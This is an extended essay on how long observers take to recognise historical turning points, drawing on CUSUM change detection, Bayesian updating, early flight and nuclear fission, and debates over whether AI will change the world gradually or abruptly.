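Between 1760 and 1830, steam raised output per worker by only about 1 per cent in total. Water wheels supplied more than three times as much power as steam engines in 1800, and steam did not catch up until 1830. Combe's marvellous spinning machine ran on water, and inventors originally developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other kinds of power. Steam became much cheaper only when engineers learned to use high pressure safely. A high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century needed 5 pounds of coal to do work that took a Watt engine 12.5. Steam's main effect on productivity came about eighty years after Watt's invention, roughly twice the delay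 that David found for electricity.

Crafts does not measure steam's indirect effects, though earlier studies judged that they were negligible before 1850. His figures might still undervalue the engines that pumped water out of mines, since so many other industries depended on coal. But the correction would have to be very large for steam to be the main cause of growth before 1830.

Watt's admirers were right to single out the steam engine, but they mistakenly thought it had already made Britain rich. Most of its contribution was still to come. Anyone who had measured steam's effect on the whole economy in 1824 would have found almost nothing, and might reasonably have made the opposite mistake of concluding that Watt did not deserve a statue.

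### Why watching one industry worked better

Within about twenty years, people who followed cotton recognised that something new was happening. Cotton exports were doubling every seven years, so a few years of trade figures showed a large change. But at the rate Crafts estimated, national output per head would have taken nearly two centuries to double.

Ministers needed about fifty years to be confident that the whole country had changed for good. They had trade figures from the start, but they also needed several censuses and a few years of peace. Factory reformers could see that children were working long hours in a new kind of building without knowing the growth rate of the economy. Thomas Percival, a Manchester doctor, was pressing for better conditions in the mills by 1796, and Parliament passed the first Factory Act in 1802.

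The economists did worse partly because they asked a harder question. Colquhoun wanted to know how much industry had grown, while Ricardo wanted to know whether growth could continue indefinitely. Someone could be right about the growth of cotton and still expect Britain to stagnate as Holland had. Wrigley argues that the most remarkable thing about the Industrial Revolution was that growth failed to slow down, not that it sped up. Nobody could have observed this in 1800, because growth would not yet have been expected to slow. Karl Marx's generation was the first to clearly expect output to keep rising rapidly. They were writing from the 1840s onwards, some seventy or eighty years after Arkwright and Watt took out their patents.

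The economists also had a theoretical reason to discount the boom in cotton, because they held that every burst of growth eventually ends. The cotton specialists had no such theory, so they could take the figures more or less at face value. This worked in this case, but it would have misled them about most earlier booms.

They had also picked the right industry, cotton, which was easier to do in hindsight. In 1785 Britain exported more than five times as much woollen cloth as cotton, so wool was the obvious industry to watch. Over the next 37 years, however, woollen exports grew by only about half a per cent a year.

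## How long it takes to detect a break from inside it

British ministers took about fifty years to be sure that industry had changed the whole country, and statisticians have studied how long such a wait has to be. They call a lasting change in the average or growth rate of a data series a *structural break*. The *detection delay* is the time between the break and the moment the data justify announcing it. The economists who studied greenbacks could search the whole war's prices at once, but someone living through a break gets the figures one at a time and has to decide after each one whether to say the trend has changed.

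### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose an economy normally grows by 2 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so growth falls between −1 and 5 per cent in about two years out of three. An economist wants to detect any rise in average growth to 5 per cent as soon as possible. A single year above 5 per cent is weak evidence of such a rise, because growth would exceed 5 per cent in about one year in six even if the average had not changed.

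The *cumulative sum* procedure, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, combines the evidence from several years:

1. Work out how likely this year's growth would be if the average had risen, and divide that by how likely it would be if nothing had changed.
2. Take the natural logarithm of the result. This is the year's score, and it is positive if the figure fits the new average better than the old one.
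3. Add the score to a running total. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Announce a break when the total reaches a fixed threshold.

In symbols, the running total *W* in year *t* is

*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *ℓ*ₜ)

and if growth varies around its average along a bell curve, the score *ℓ* is

*ℓ*ₜ = (*d* ÷ *σ*²) × (*x*ₜ − *m* − *d*/2)

Here *x* is the year's growth, *m* is the old average, *d* is the size of the shift and *σ* is the standard deviation. In the example, the score is (growth − 3.5) ÷ 3, so any year above 3.5 per cent, halfway between the two averages, counts as evidence of a break. A threshold of about 2.85 would produce one false alarm a century.

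| Year | Growth | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | −1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.5% | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.5% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0% | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 8.0% | +1.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 6.5% | +1.0 | 3.0 |

In the sixth year, the economist announces a break. Resetting the total to zero after the poor first year keeps that year from counting against a break that began in the second.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how a lower threshold can detect a change sooner but risks more false alarms. In one simulation, the average of a series rose by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 readings, too little to see on a graph. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the change after another 60 readings. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but would also have set off a false alarm at reading 112.

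A fast sensor takes sixty readings in a second, while annual statistics need sixty years to provide as many. Bouscasse and colleagues found that England's annual productivity growth rose by only about 0.3 percentage points in the early nineteenth century. If yearly growth had a standard deviation of 3 points, that rise was a tenth of a standard deviation.

### How the delay depends on the size of the shift

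A simple formula gives the approximate delay:

detection delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) ÷ information per observation

The information in an observation is the average score it adds after the break. If the variation follows a bell curve, this equals *d*² ÷ (2*σ*²), where *d* is the size of the shift and *σ* is the standard deviation, so doubling the shift cuts the delay to a quarter. The table applies the formula to annual growth with a standard deviation of 3 points and one false alarm a century. The last column comes from a more exact calculation.

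| Rise in average growth | Information per year | Delay by the simple formula | More exact delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 point** | 0.06 | 83 years | 23 years |
| **2 points** | 0.22 | 21 years | 10 years |
| **3 points** | 0.5 | 9 years | 6 years |
| **5 points** | 1.4 | 3 years | 3 years |
| **10 points** | 5.6 | 1 year | 1 year |

The simple formula is accurate only when false alarms are very rare. For a 1-point shift, it gives a threshold of 4.6, which would produce a false alarm less than once in a thousand years. Lowering the threshold until false alarms actually occur once a century cuts the delay from 83 years to about 23. An economist would still wait most of a career to detect a 1-point shift, but could announce a 10-point shift almost as soon as the first figures arrived.

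Guarding against false alarms also lengthens the delay much more when the shift is small. If the economist will accept only one false alarm in a thousand years, the more exact estimate of the delay rises from 23 years to 56 for a 1-point shift, but by only a few months for a 10-point shift.

According to Xie and colleagues, a slightly modified CUSUM achieves the shortest possible worst-case delay for any given rate of false alarms. To detect a break much sooner without raising more false alarms, the economist therefore needs more informative data rather than a cleverer method.

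### Two breaks in American productivity

Growth in American output per hour has twice shifted by about the amount in the table's middle row. It was about 3 per cent a year until the mid-1960s, about 1.5 per cent in the 1970s, and nearly 3 per cent again in the late 1990s. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, note that each shift was about as large as the standard deviation of yearly growth. CUSUM would therefore need roughly six years to detect one.

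Edge and colleagues conclude that economists needed about five years to appreciate the full size of the slowdown in US productivity growth in the 1970s. The president's Council of Economic Advisers put long-run growth at 2.8 per cent in 1970, 2.4 per cent in 1974, 2.1 per cent in 1977 and 1.5 per cent in 1979. Productivity growth sped up again in the mid-1990s, but in 1997 the economist Alan Blinder still put the trend at 1.1 per cent, the average of the previous 23 years. Official and professional forecasts changed little until 1999 and then jumped in 2000.

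A very simple rule reproduces these forecasts closely:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest growth − old estimate)

Someone following this rule moves their forecast about an eighth of the way towards each new figure, and takes about six years to adjust to half of a lasting shift. A forecaster who adjusted faster would have mistaken many ordinary good years for a new era, though this pace looks slow in hindsight.

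More accurate initial figures would shorten the delay only a little. Government statisticians often revise productivity figures years later, but Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) find that people change their view of the trend mainly because of growth in later years rather than the revisions. Combining several kinds of data helps more. In *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, Kahn and Rich added other economic variables to the productivity figures, and their model detected changes in the trend within a year or two.

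### Why one industry reveals a break sooner

The same arithmetic explains why people who followed cotton noticed the Industrial Revolution first. Suppose an industry makes up 2 per cent of an economy, and its growth suddenly rises from 2 to 22 per cent a year. Even if the industry's growth normally varies by 10 points, each year of data provides 2 units of information. An economist watching the industry could therefore announce a break after a little over two years.

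National growth would at first rise by only 0.4 points, too little to detect among yearly swings of 3 points. The break would show in the national figures only after about twelve years, when the industry would make up 15 per cent of the economy and add 3 points to national growth.

But the economist might not know in advance to watch cotton. Someone who watched 50 industries, allowing each one false alarm a century, would announce a false break every two years on average. To keep the total to one a century, they would have to allow each industry only one false alarm in 5,000 years. The delay in detecting the break in cotton would then rise from just over two years to about four, which is still much faster than waiting for the national figures.

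### Starting from a low probability

Unlike CUSUM, Bayes' rule, which is behind the results for the diplomats' cables, takes account of how likely a break was before the evidence arrived. To update the odds that a claim is true, it multiplies them by the *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose that one in 1,000 events that commentators call historic is a watershed, and that 90 per cent of watersheds dominate the news for a month, but only 5 per cent of the other events do. A month of headlines then has a Bayes factor of 18. It raises the odds that an event is a watershed from 1:999 to 18:999, a probability of just under 2 per cent.

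The Bayes factors of independent signs multiply, however, so a second sign of the same strength would raise the probability to 24 per cent and a third to 85 per cent. Three newspapers quoting the same expert are not independent, so together they count as closer to one sign than three.

Each year of growth figures also multiplies the odds that a break has occurred. Raising those odds from 1 to 999 to even would take about 14 years of data on average after a 3-point shift, but little more than a year after a 10-point shift. A low starting probability is therefore a much more serious obstacle to recognising small breaks than huge ones.

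An observer who is unsure whether a break has occurred can report a probability and update it as new data arrive. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), for instance, put the probability that American productivity had entered a period of high growth at 41 per cent. A business might reasonably build a factory on those odds, but they are too low for a historian to conclude that a new era has begun.

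### MacAskill's case against the hinge of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", because people were gaining enormous new powers and the next few centuries would be the most dangerous. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues against a strong version of this claim. He measures a time's influence by how much good a person can expect to do by using resources directly, rather than investing them for later. The claim he tests is that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live, out of an astronomical number. His main argument runs as follows:

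1. Before looking at the evidence, people should treat themselves as a random sample of everyone who will ever live.
2. If humanity survives, at least 100 trillion people may be still to come, so the chance of being among the million most influential is at most 1 in 100 million.
3. Raising that chance to 1 in 10 would require a Bayes factor of more than 10 million.
4. A medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and the arguments that this century is so important are much less rigorous than a trial.

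MacAskill adds that the claim that people live at the most important time ever is "fishy". If someone deals a pack of cards in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled it. Likewise, people should suspect an argument that leads them to this conclusion. If a mistaken argument would look this convincing one time in 100, the argument's Bayes factor cannot exceed 100.

Li Si, an adviser in the Chinese state of Qin, was right that he was living at a turning point. He urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages", and in 221 BCE Qin completed the conquest and founded China's first unified empire. MacAskill quotes Li Si as an example of people overrating their own time, but only the figure of 10,000 ages was an exaggeration.

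MacAskill's argument is much weaker against the claim that a given time is an ordinary watershed, because there can be many watersheds but only one most influential time. If a society goes through one watershed a century on average, the chance that a given decade contains one is about 1 in 10 before anyone looks at the evidence. A sudden rise in growth would be good evidence of a watershed, but it would not show that no later time will matter more.

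### Replies about the starting probability

The philosopher Toby Ord objected that early times are more likely to be decisive, because some events, such as human extinction, can happen only once and prevent any later turning point. He proposed a starting assumption under which the chance of such an event in the next period, after *n* periods without one, is 1 ÷ (2*n* + 2). Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for the coming century is about 1 in 4,000. Ord preferred to measure history in lives rather than years. He estimated that, by this measure, the coming century counts for about a twentieth as much as all history so far, which raises the chance to about 1 in 40.

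MacAskill replies that the answer depends heavily on when one starts counting, and that Ord's assumption implies the decisive time has probably already passed. The second objection is a good one, because under Ord's assumption the chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without a decisive event was only a little over 1 per cent. But MacAskill's and Ord's starting assumptions differ by a factor of more than a million, and neither can show that his own is correct.

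Mogensen (2022) argues in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that MacAskill tested the wrong claim. MacAskill's version assumes a vast future, so anyone who knew it was true would also know that humanity was in no danger of dying out soon. But Parfit thought the present was critical because humanity might die out. If early extinction is possible, the starting probability is the average of 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of people alive now or in the future, in millions. That can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of *N*.

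Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the 7.7 billion people in Mogensen's example are the last. If they are, the million most influential make up one person in 7,700. This possibility alone makes the starting probability of being among that million at least 1 in 77,000, compared with MacAskill's figure of 1 in a million trillion for a future of a trillion trillion people. With Mogensen's correction, Parfit's claim no longer requires impossibly strong evidence. The correction gives much less support to the claim that people today will be more influential than trillions of successors, because nearly all the extra probability comes from futures with no successors.

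MacAskill also argues from past trends that later generations will probably know better than ours and have more influence. People today can do more good than a European of 1600, who might have believed in werewolves and thought slavery natural, and he expects this trend to continue. Mogensen points out that this argument assumes the present is more influential than any earlier time, a claim that by MacAskill's own standard should also require extraordinary evidence.

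MacAskill took fast economic growth to be the most serious evidence against his view. If the economy grew by even 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, it would by then be producing 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Rapid growth must therefore be a brief phase, and people living through it are in an unusual position. He thought this made it plausible that the most influential time would fall within the next few thousand years, but that it gave little reason to pick this century.

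He has since become much less sceptical. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he said he had been informally comparing two ways of forecasting. One assumes that the present is typical and that broad trends will continue, while the other relies on understanding particular causes. He thought the second had done better at predicting the spread of COVID-19, solar power and progress in AI. He also thought the evidence about AI had become far stronger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he co-wrote, considers how AI might produce a century's worth of technological progress in a few years.

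MacAskill was reasonable to change his mind if the evidence had changed, but an informal record of successes is weak support for the same reason that a list of famous misses is. He said he wished he had kept score more formally. He also said that skilled forecasters do not share many of his current views.

### Where the statistical model fails

To use CUSUM, people have to agree on what to measure, and even economists studying the distant past with hindsight struggle to do so. In 2021 Bouscasse and colleagues estimated that English productivity grew by 4 per cent a decade from 1600 until 1810, then much faster. In a 2023 draft they put the break around 1760 and the earlier rate at 3 per cent, and they changed both again in their latest version. For the fall of the Berlin Wall, it is not even clear which series an observer should have followed.

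The table of delays also assumes that the observer knows what the new average will be and is only waiting to see whether it has arrived. In practice the observer doesn't know this, and growth may speed up gradually, or jump and then fall back. The Congressional Budget Office raised its estimate of America's long-run productivity growth from 1.3 per cent in 1995 to 2.7 per cent in 2001, then cut it to 2.2 per cent a year later. Some versions of CUSUM test for many possible shifts at once, but no method can distinguish a lasting rise from a ten-year boom until the ten years have passed.

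Finally, recognising a break can change how an economy behaves, just as the deputies' interpretation of the fall of the Bastille changed the French Revolution. Edge and colleagues modelled a permanent rise in productivity growth. When everyone in the model recognised it at once, interest rates rose, and employment and investment fell sharply. When people learned slowly and at first thought the rise was temporary, the model produced a long boom like that of the late 1990s.

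## How aviation and nuclear fission were judged when new

An invention with a definite date should be easier to recognise than a shift in productivity, which may take ten years of figures to detect. On 17 December 1903, Wilbur and Orville Wright made the first four sustained, controlled flights in a powered aeroplane. If people usually notice breaks at once, as bumpy theories predict, they should have noticed this one.

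To recognise an invention, people have to accept that it works and then judge how much will follow from it. The Wrights' contemporaries got both wrong, often for different reasons.

### What the newspapers printed

*Here's How It Was Really Reported* (Young, 1970) finds that newspapers printed a good deal about the Wright brothers' first flights, most of it false, contrary to the popular story that they ignored the flights. A reporter in Norfolk, Virginia, heard about the brothers' telegram to their father but could not reach them or any witness, and Orville later called the reporter's story 99 per cent wrong. The Associated Press sent newspapers across the country a version in which the machine flew three miles at a height of 60 feet. The longest flight actually covered 852 feet at a height of about 10 feet (GenealogyBank, *On This Day a Dream Came True the Wright Brothers Flew*). Scientific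 American's first account, quoted in Wright Brothers History (2025), described someone pushing the machine off a 100-foot sand dune, which made the flight sound more like a glide.

Frank Tunison, who represented the Associated Press in the Wrights' home town of Dayton, Ohio, made a different mistake. When he heard that the longest flight had lasted 57 seconds, he reportedly said that 57 minutes might have been news. He seems to have believed that the Wrights had flown but thought it unimportant.

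Tunison's reaction was more reasonable than it sounds. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) suggests that the first version of a new technology is almost always of little practical use, but that improvements follow quickly. In October 1905 Wilbur flew 24 miles, nearly 150 times as far as the best flight of 1903. Even the inventors underestimated the value of their work. In *They Wouldn't Believe the Wrights Had Flown* (Kelly, 1940), Orville said he thought the brothers might have accepted $10,000 for the worldwide rights just after the first flights.

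### Why people did not believe the Wrights

The Wright brothers flew in 1904 and 1905 over a cow pasture eight miles from Dayton, beside a public road and an electric railway. Passengers who had seen them flying went to the Dayton Daily News to ask why it printed nothing about it. "We just didn't believe it," its former city editor told Kelly. Luther Beard, managing editor of the Dayton Journal, often rode home with the brothers and asked them to let him know if they ever did anything unusual. When he asked Orville whether they had really stayed up for five minutes, Orville said they often did, so casually that Beard decided there was no story.

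Some journalists also lacked the concept they needed, as Darwin had at Cwm Idwal. They did not understand the difference between an airship, which floats because its gas is lighter than air, and an aeroplane, which is heavier than air and stays up by moving through it. Alberto Santos-Dumont had flown an airship around the Eiffel Tower in 1901, so a machine that circled a pasture did not impress them.

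Scientific American had described the 1903 flight as successful, but its editors doubted reports of the much longer flights of 1905. In *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance* (1906), they argued that if the reports were true, the American reporter, who "comes down the chimney when the door is locked in his face", would have published the story long ago. This form of argument is sound, because silence is evidence against a claim that would normally make news. But Kelly suggests that people who saw the machine from passing trains decided it could not be a flying machine because the papers would have mentioned it. Each group took the other's silence as evidence, much as East Europeans before 1989 took one another's pretended loyalty as real.

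People could easily confirm the Wright brothers' flights by asking witnesses. In December 1905 Henry Weaver, an Ohio businessman, went to Dayton to investigate for his brother-in-law, a member of the French Aero Club, and was convinced by the end of his visit. Scientific American's editors sent questions to 17 witnesses, received 11 replies and withdrew their doubts on 7 April 1906, as *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (1906) records. But second-hand testimony was less persuasive. When members of the French Aero Club heard Weaver's report, they argued late into the night and nearly all remained sceptical.

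Kelly insists that the Wrights were not secretive, but he was their authorised biographer. The brothers made no flights in 1906 or 1907, while they were trying to sell the machine. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (December 1905), Wright admitted that agreeing a price would be easier than "overcoming incredulity" without revealing enough for others to copy the design.

Earlier false alarms also made people wary. The US War Department had given $50,000 to Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, whose flying machine fell into the Potomac River nine days before the Wrights flew. When the Wrights offered the department their machine in 1905, officials replied that they could not pay for experiments, although the brothers had not asked them to.

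### The public flights of 1908

On 8 August 1908 Wilbur Wright flew two circuits of a racecourse near Le Mans in less than two minutes. He had stayed up for 38 minutes in 1905, but this time journalists and French aviators were watching. A week later The Spectator (1908) reported that the French, who had generally disbelieved the stories from America, now enthusiastically admitted that he was ahead of everyone. American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly* quotes an onlooker who said that "a new era in mechanical flight has commenced". In September Orville flew for the US Army at Fort Myer, near Washington, before fewer than a thousand people. Theodore Roosevelt's son remembered that they gasped because they had not expected the machine to leave the ground.

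After these flights it was clear that people could fly, but not what flying would change. Alexander Graham Bell, the inventor of the telephone, was among the first scientists to believe the Wrights, but in 1907 he still feared that their speed of 34 miles an hour was too dangerous for the aeroplane ever to be practical.

### From "moonshine" to the atomic bomb

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the methods of the time, which used far more energy than they released. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, read a report of the speech and soon thought of another method. If a neutron, one of the particles in a nucleus, could break open an atom and release two more neutrons, those could break open two more atoms, whose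 neutrons could break open four, and so on. Szilard patented this *chain reaction* in 1934 and had the British Admiralty keep the patent secret, but he did not know which element would work.

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, fired neutrons at uranium and found barium, an element just over half as heavy. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch realised that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process they called *fission*. They used Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*² to calculate that the fragments weighed slightly less than the original nucleus because some of its mass had become energy, about 200 million electronvolts, compared with about four electronvolts from burning one atom of carbon.

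Szilard had nearly given up. On 21 December, before he heard the news, he told the Admiralty in a letter that there was no longer any point in keeping his patent. Five weeks later he sent a telegram asking it to disregard the letter.

Niels Bohr announced the discovery of fission to American physicists in Washington on 26 January 1939, and several laboratories confirmed it within days. A student of Robert Oppenheimer remembered seeing a crude drawing of a bomb on Oppenheimer's blackboard within about a week. Oppenheimer later directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. In March, teams in New York and Paris found that fission released extra neutrons, so a chain reaction might be possible. On 2 August Einstein signed a letter, which Leo Szilard had persuaded him to send, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on a bomb, according to Physics World's *Leo Szilard the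 physicist who envisaged nuclear weapons*.

Szilard also urged physicists to stop publishing their results. The Paris team refused, and in May 1940 the New York Times ran a front-page story about the enormous power that uranium might release. But American physicists had begun to withhold papers by then, and the subject soon disappeared from their journals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed the gap, concluded that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Silence had misled Scientific American's editors in 1906, but Flerov could learn a great deal from it because he knew how much physicists had been publishing before.

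Most people learned about the atomic bomb on 6 August 1945, when President Truman announced that an American aircraft had dropped one on Hiroshima. Within days newspapers were writing about an atomic age.

| | Powered flight | Nuclear fission |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | First flights, December 1903 | Discovery, December 1938 |
| **Specialists accept the fact** | Aero Club of America, March 1906: 2 years 3 months | American physicists, January 1939: about 6 weeks |
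| **The public accepts it** | August 1908: 4 years 8 months | August 1945: 6 years 8 months |
| **Delay after a public demonstration** | Days | Days |

The public took longer to learn about fission largely because governments hid the work, not because people were slow to understand it. It is easier to compare how long specialists took to accept each advance. A physicist with uranium and a neutron source could repeat the Berlin experiment in an evening, but an aviator who doubted the Wrights had to build an aeroplane or trust a witness.

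### Yudkowsky's fire alarm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, uses both inventions as examples in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Seventy-five per cent of the students who were alone reported the smoke, compared with 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

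Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire, but everyone hears an alarm, so nobody looks foolish for reacting. He then argues roughly as follows:

1. People hesitate to act on a danger because they fear looking foolish, though they tell themselves that they are merely uncertain.
2. A sign that everybody accepted would free them to act.
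3. Experts cannot provide one, because even inventors misjudge how close they are. In 1901 Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor three years later, was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible.
4. Progress in AI will always be open to interpretation. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned partly that chess was easier for machines than they had thought.
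5. No such sign will therefore appear before AGI exists, and people who wait for one will act too late.

His historical examples are weaker than they look. Wilbur told the story about himself in a speech in 1908, when the contrast with his success made it a good joke. Fermi's estimate comes from the recollections of Szilard, who said that Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. One success does not prove that a ten per cent estimate was wrong, and Rabi thought it was high enough to act on.

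A good forecaster can seem badly wrong just before an event. One commenter on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* imagines rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a one. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the one comes up. Likewise, if an invention has a 2 per cent chance of arriving each year, the expected wait is always fifty years, but there is about a 1 in 25 chance that it will arrive within two years. A forecaster who predicts a fifty-year wait shortly before the invention arrives may therefore be skilled, but the forecast still gives no warning.

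Fermi did get a warning, because he could measure his progress. He tracked *k*, the average number of neutrons in each generation of a chain reaction for every neutron in the previous one. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows. In 1941 Fermi's team estimated that even an infinitely large pile of the uranium and graphite they were testing would have a *k* of only 0.87, so 1,000 neutrons would dwindle to about one after 50 generations. They improved the materials and the design, and on 2 December 1942 their reactor in Chicago reached 1.0006. The reaction became self-sustaining abruptly, but they had been watching *k* rise for more than a year. Yudkowsky accepts that Fermi was no longer sceptical three months beforehand, but he is still right that outsiders had no access to such measurements.

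### Grace's reply

Grace (2021), who led the AI Impacts study of discontinuities, agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious, but doubts that they need a fire alarm to overcome it. People often ignore real fire alarms. In a filmed version of the smoke experiment, the people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing.

Grace thinks concern usually grows by degrees. One person asks whether others smell smoke, another goes to look, and each remark makes the next less embarrassing. Biologists' worries about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, spread from a few people to an international conference in 1975, although some scientists objected until the end. Hiroshima comes closest to an alarm that everyone heard, but Japan had still not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later. Grace also points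 out that people build fire alarms and agree in advance what to do when they ring, so institutions could choose their own triggers for AI.

The early history of fission fits Grace's account better than Yudkowsky's. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium in October 1939, more than three years before the first reactor worked, on the basis of a letter from Einstein about a possibility that was still disputed. But the committee began with only $6,000 for research, and governments were unusually willing to listen because a war had started. Yudkowsky is probably right that no sign will convince everyone in advance, but this case suggests that a government can begin to act before everyone is convinced.

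Alarms can also come too early. *The Lemoine Effect*, a page written to accompany Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's later book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the most easily alarmed person raises each concern about AI first, when it is still exaggerated. People rightly dismiss the concern, then struggle to take it seriously once the technology has improved. The War Department's response to the Wrights after Langley's failure looks like an example of this.

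### Choosing the examples

Yudkowsky chose two inventions that arrived sooner than experts expected. Someone who chose flying cars or fusion power stations could argue just as easily that experts are too optimistic. Ord (2022), discussing the atomic bomb, says that a technology's development depends partly on chance and might not go the same way twice, so the bomb's history can suggest dangers to look out for but can't reliably show how another technology will develop.

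Yudkowsky can reply that he does not claim experts are always too pessimistic. He says that they predict "fifty years" whether an invention is fifty years away or two, so the prediction carries little information. That may be true, but two cases cannot establish it. A fair test would need dated predictions about many technologies, including some that never arrived, chosen without regard to how they turned out.

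The airship is a good example of a revolution that failed. On 5 August 1908, three days before Wilbur Wright flew at Le Mans, a storm tore Count Ferdinand von Zeppelin's latest airship from its moorings near Stuttgart and it burned. Germans donated more than six million marks so that he could build another, and in November the Kaiser called him the greatest German of the twentieth century. Their enthusiasm was understandable, because Zeppelin's airship had flown for twelve hours that July, while Wilbur's first flight in France lasted less than two minutes. But passenger airships almost disappeared after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, and aeroplanes have since carried billions of people.

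### What made recognition quick

A public demonstration was the fastest way to convince people that an invention worked, but it did much less to show how important the invention would be. Hundreds of thousands of Germans saw airships fly and drew the wrong conclusion about the future of travel.

When others could measure an effect, specialists could agree on it without a public demonstration, and could more easily reject false alarms. In March 1989 two chemists at the University of Utah announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, and journalists hailed it as a source of almost limitless energy. Other laboratories tried to repeat the experiment, and within about two months most physicists had concluded that the claim was wrong.

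The best guide to an invention or discovery's importance was a theory of what would follow from it. Meitner and Frisch could calculate the energy released by splitting a uranium nucleus before anyone had built a reactor, and once physicists found that fission also released extra neutrons, they had good reason to think a bomb might be possible. Theory also gave some reason to prefer aeroplanes to airships. A cubic metre of hydrogen lifts only a little over a kilogram, however good the engine, so a heavier load requires a bigger ship. A wing's lift increases with the square of its speed, so an aeroplane that flies twice as fast can support four times the weight.

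A plausible theory can mislead. In October 1903 the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that an aeroplane could never land safely, because once it stopped in the air it would fall as "a dead mass". He had not considered that a pilot could touch down while still moving, as Orville Wright did at Kitty Hawk eight weeks later.

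## The dispute over whether AI will change the world gradually or abruptly

In 1939 physicists could calculate how much energy a splitting nucleus released, so they had good reason to take the idea of a bomb seriously. Nobody has an equally good theory of what will follow from AI, so people who watch the same systems improve expect very different futures. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes two camps. One thinks AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the car, and will bring bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and late regulation much as earlier ones did. The other thinks AI will soon improve itself and disrupt society in a way no earlier technology could.

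Those who expect AI to change the world gradually and those who expect it to happen abruptly only roughly match smooth and bumpy theories of history. Change can be continuous and still extremely fast, and a sudden technical advance can take decades to affect the economy.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI will change the world gradually. They also call electricity a normal technology, so "normal" does not mean minor. They distinguish invention, which produces new methods such as large language models, from innovation, which turns those methods into useful products. Diffusion comes last, as people adopt the products, and as businesses, habits and laws adjust.

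Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden change in the economy. The program AlphaZero could learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself because losing a practice game harms no one. Developers of self-driving cars also used each improvement to collect better data for the next, but they needed more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Hospitals also have good reason to adopt AI slowly. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests. But one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases.

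A product can also reach people much faster than it changes their work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "deployment is not diffusion", because a company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight and most of them may hardly use it. They suggest that AI seems to spread faster than it does because everyone now has to decide immediately whether to use each new feature, whereas in the 1990s people could put off that decision until they could afford a computer.

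People who expect gradual change take their main historical example from Paul David's study of factories, whose owners had to redesign them before they could benefit from electricity. The comparison may be less reliable for AI, because AI might help people plan a new factory or retrain its workers, which an electric motor could not do. That could shorten the delay without removing it, since people would still need to construct buildings, change laws and learn which systems to trust.

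Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that artificial general intelligence will be a milestone with sudden effects. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they contrast it with the atomic bomb, whose explosion was unmistakable and changed the world at once. An AI system might pass every test its makers set and still fail at ordinary jobs. If AGI instead means AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, nobody could confirm that it existed until businesses had tried it across the economy. They conclude that people could identify AGI only in retrospect.

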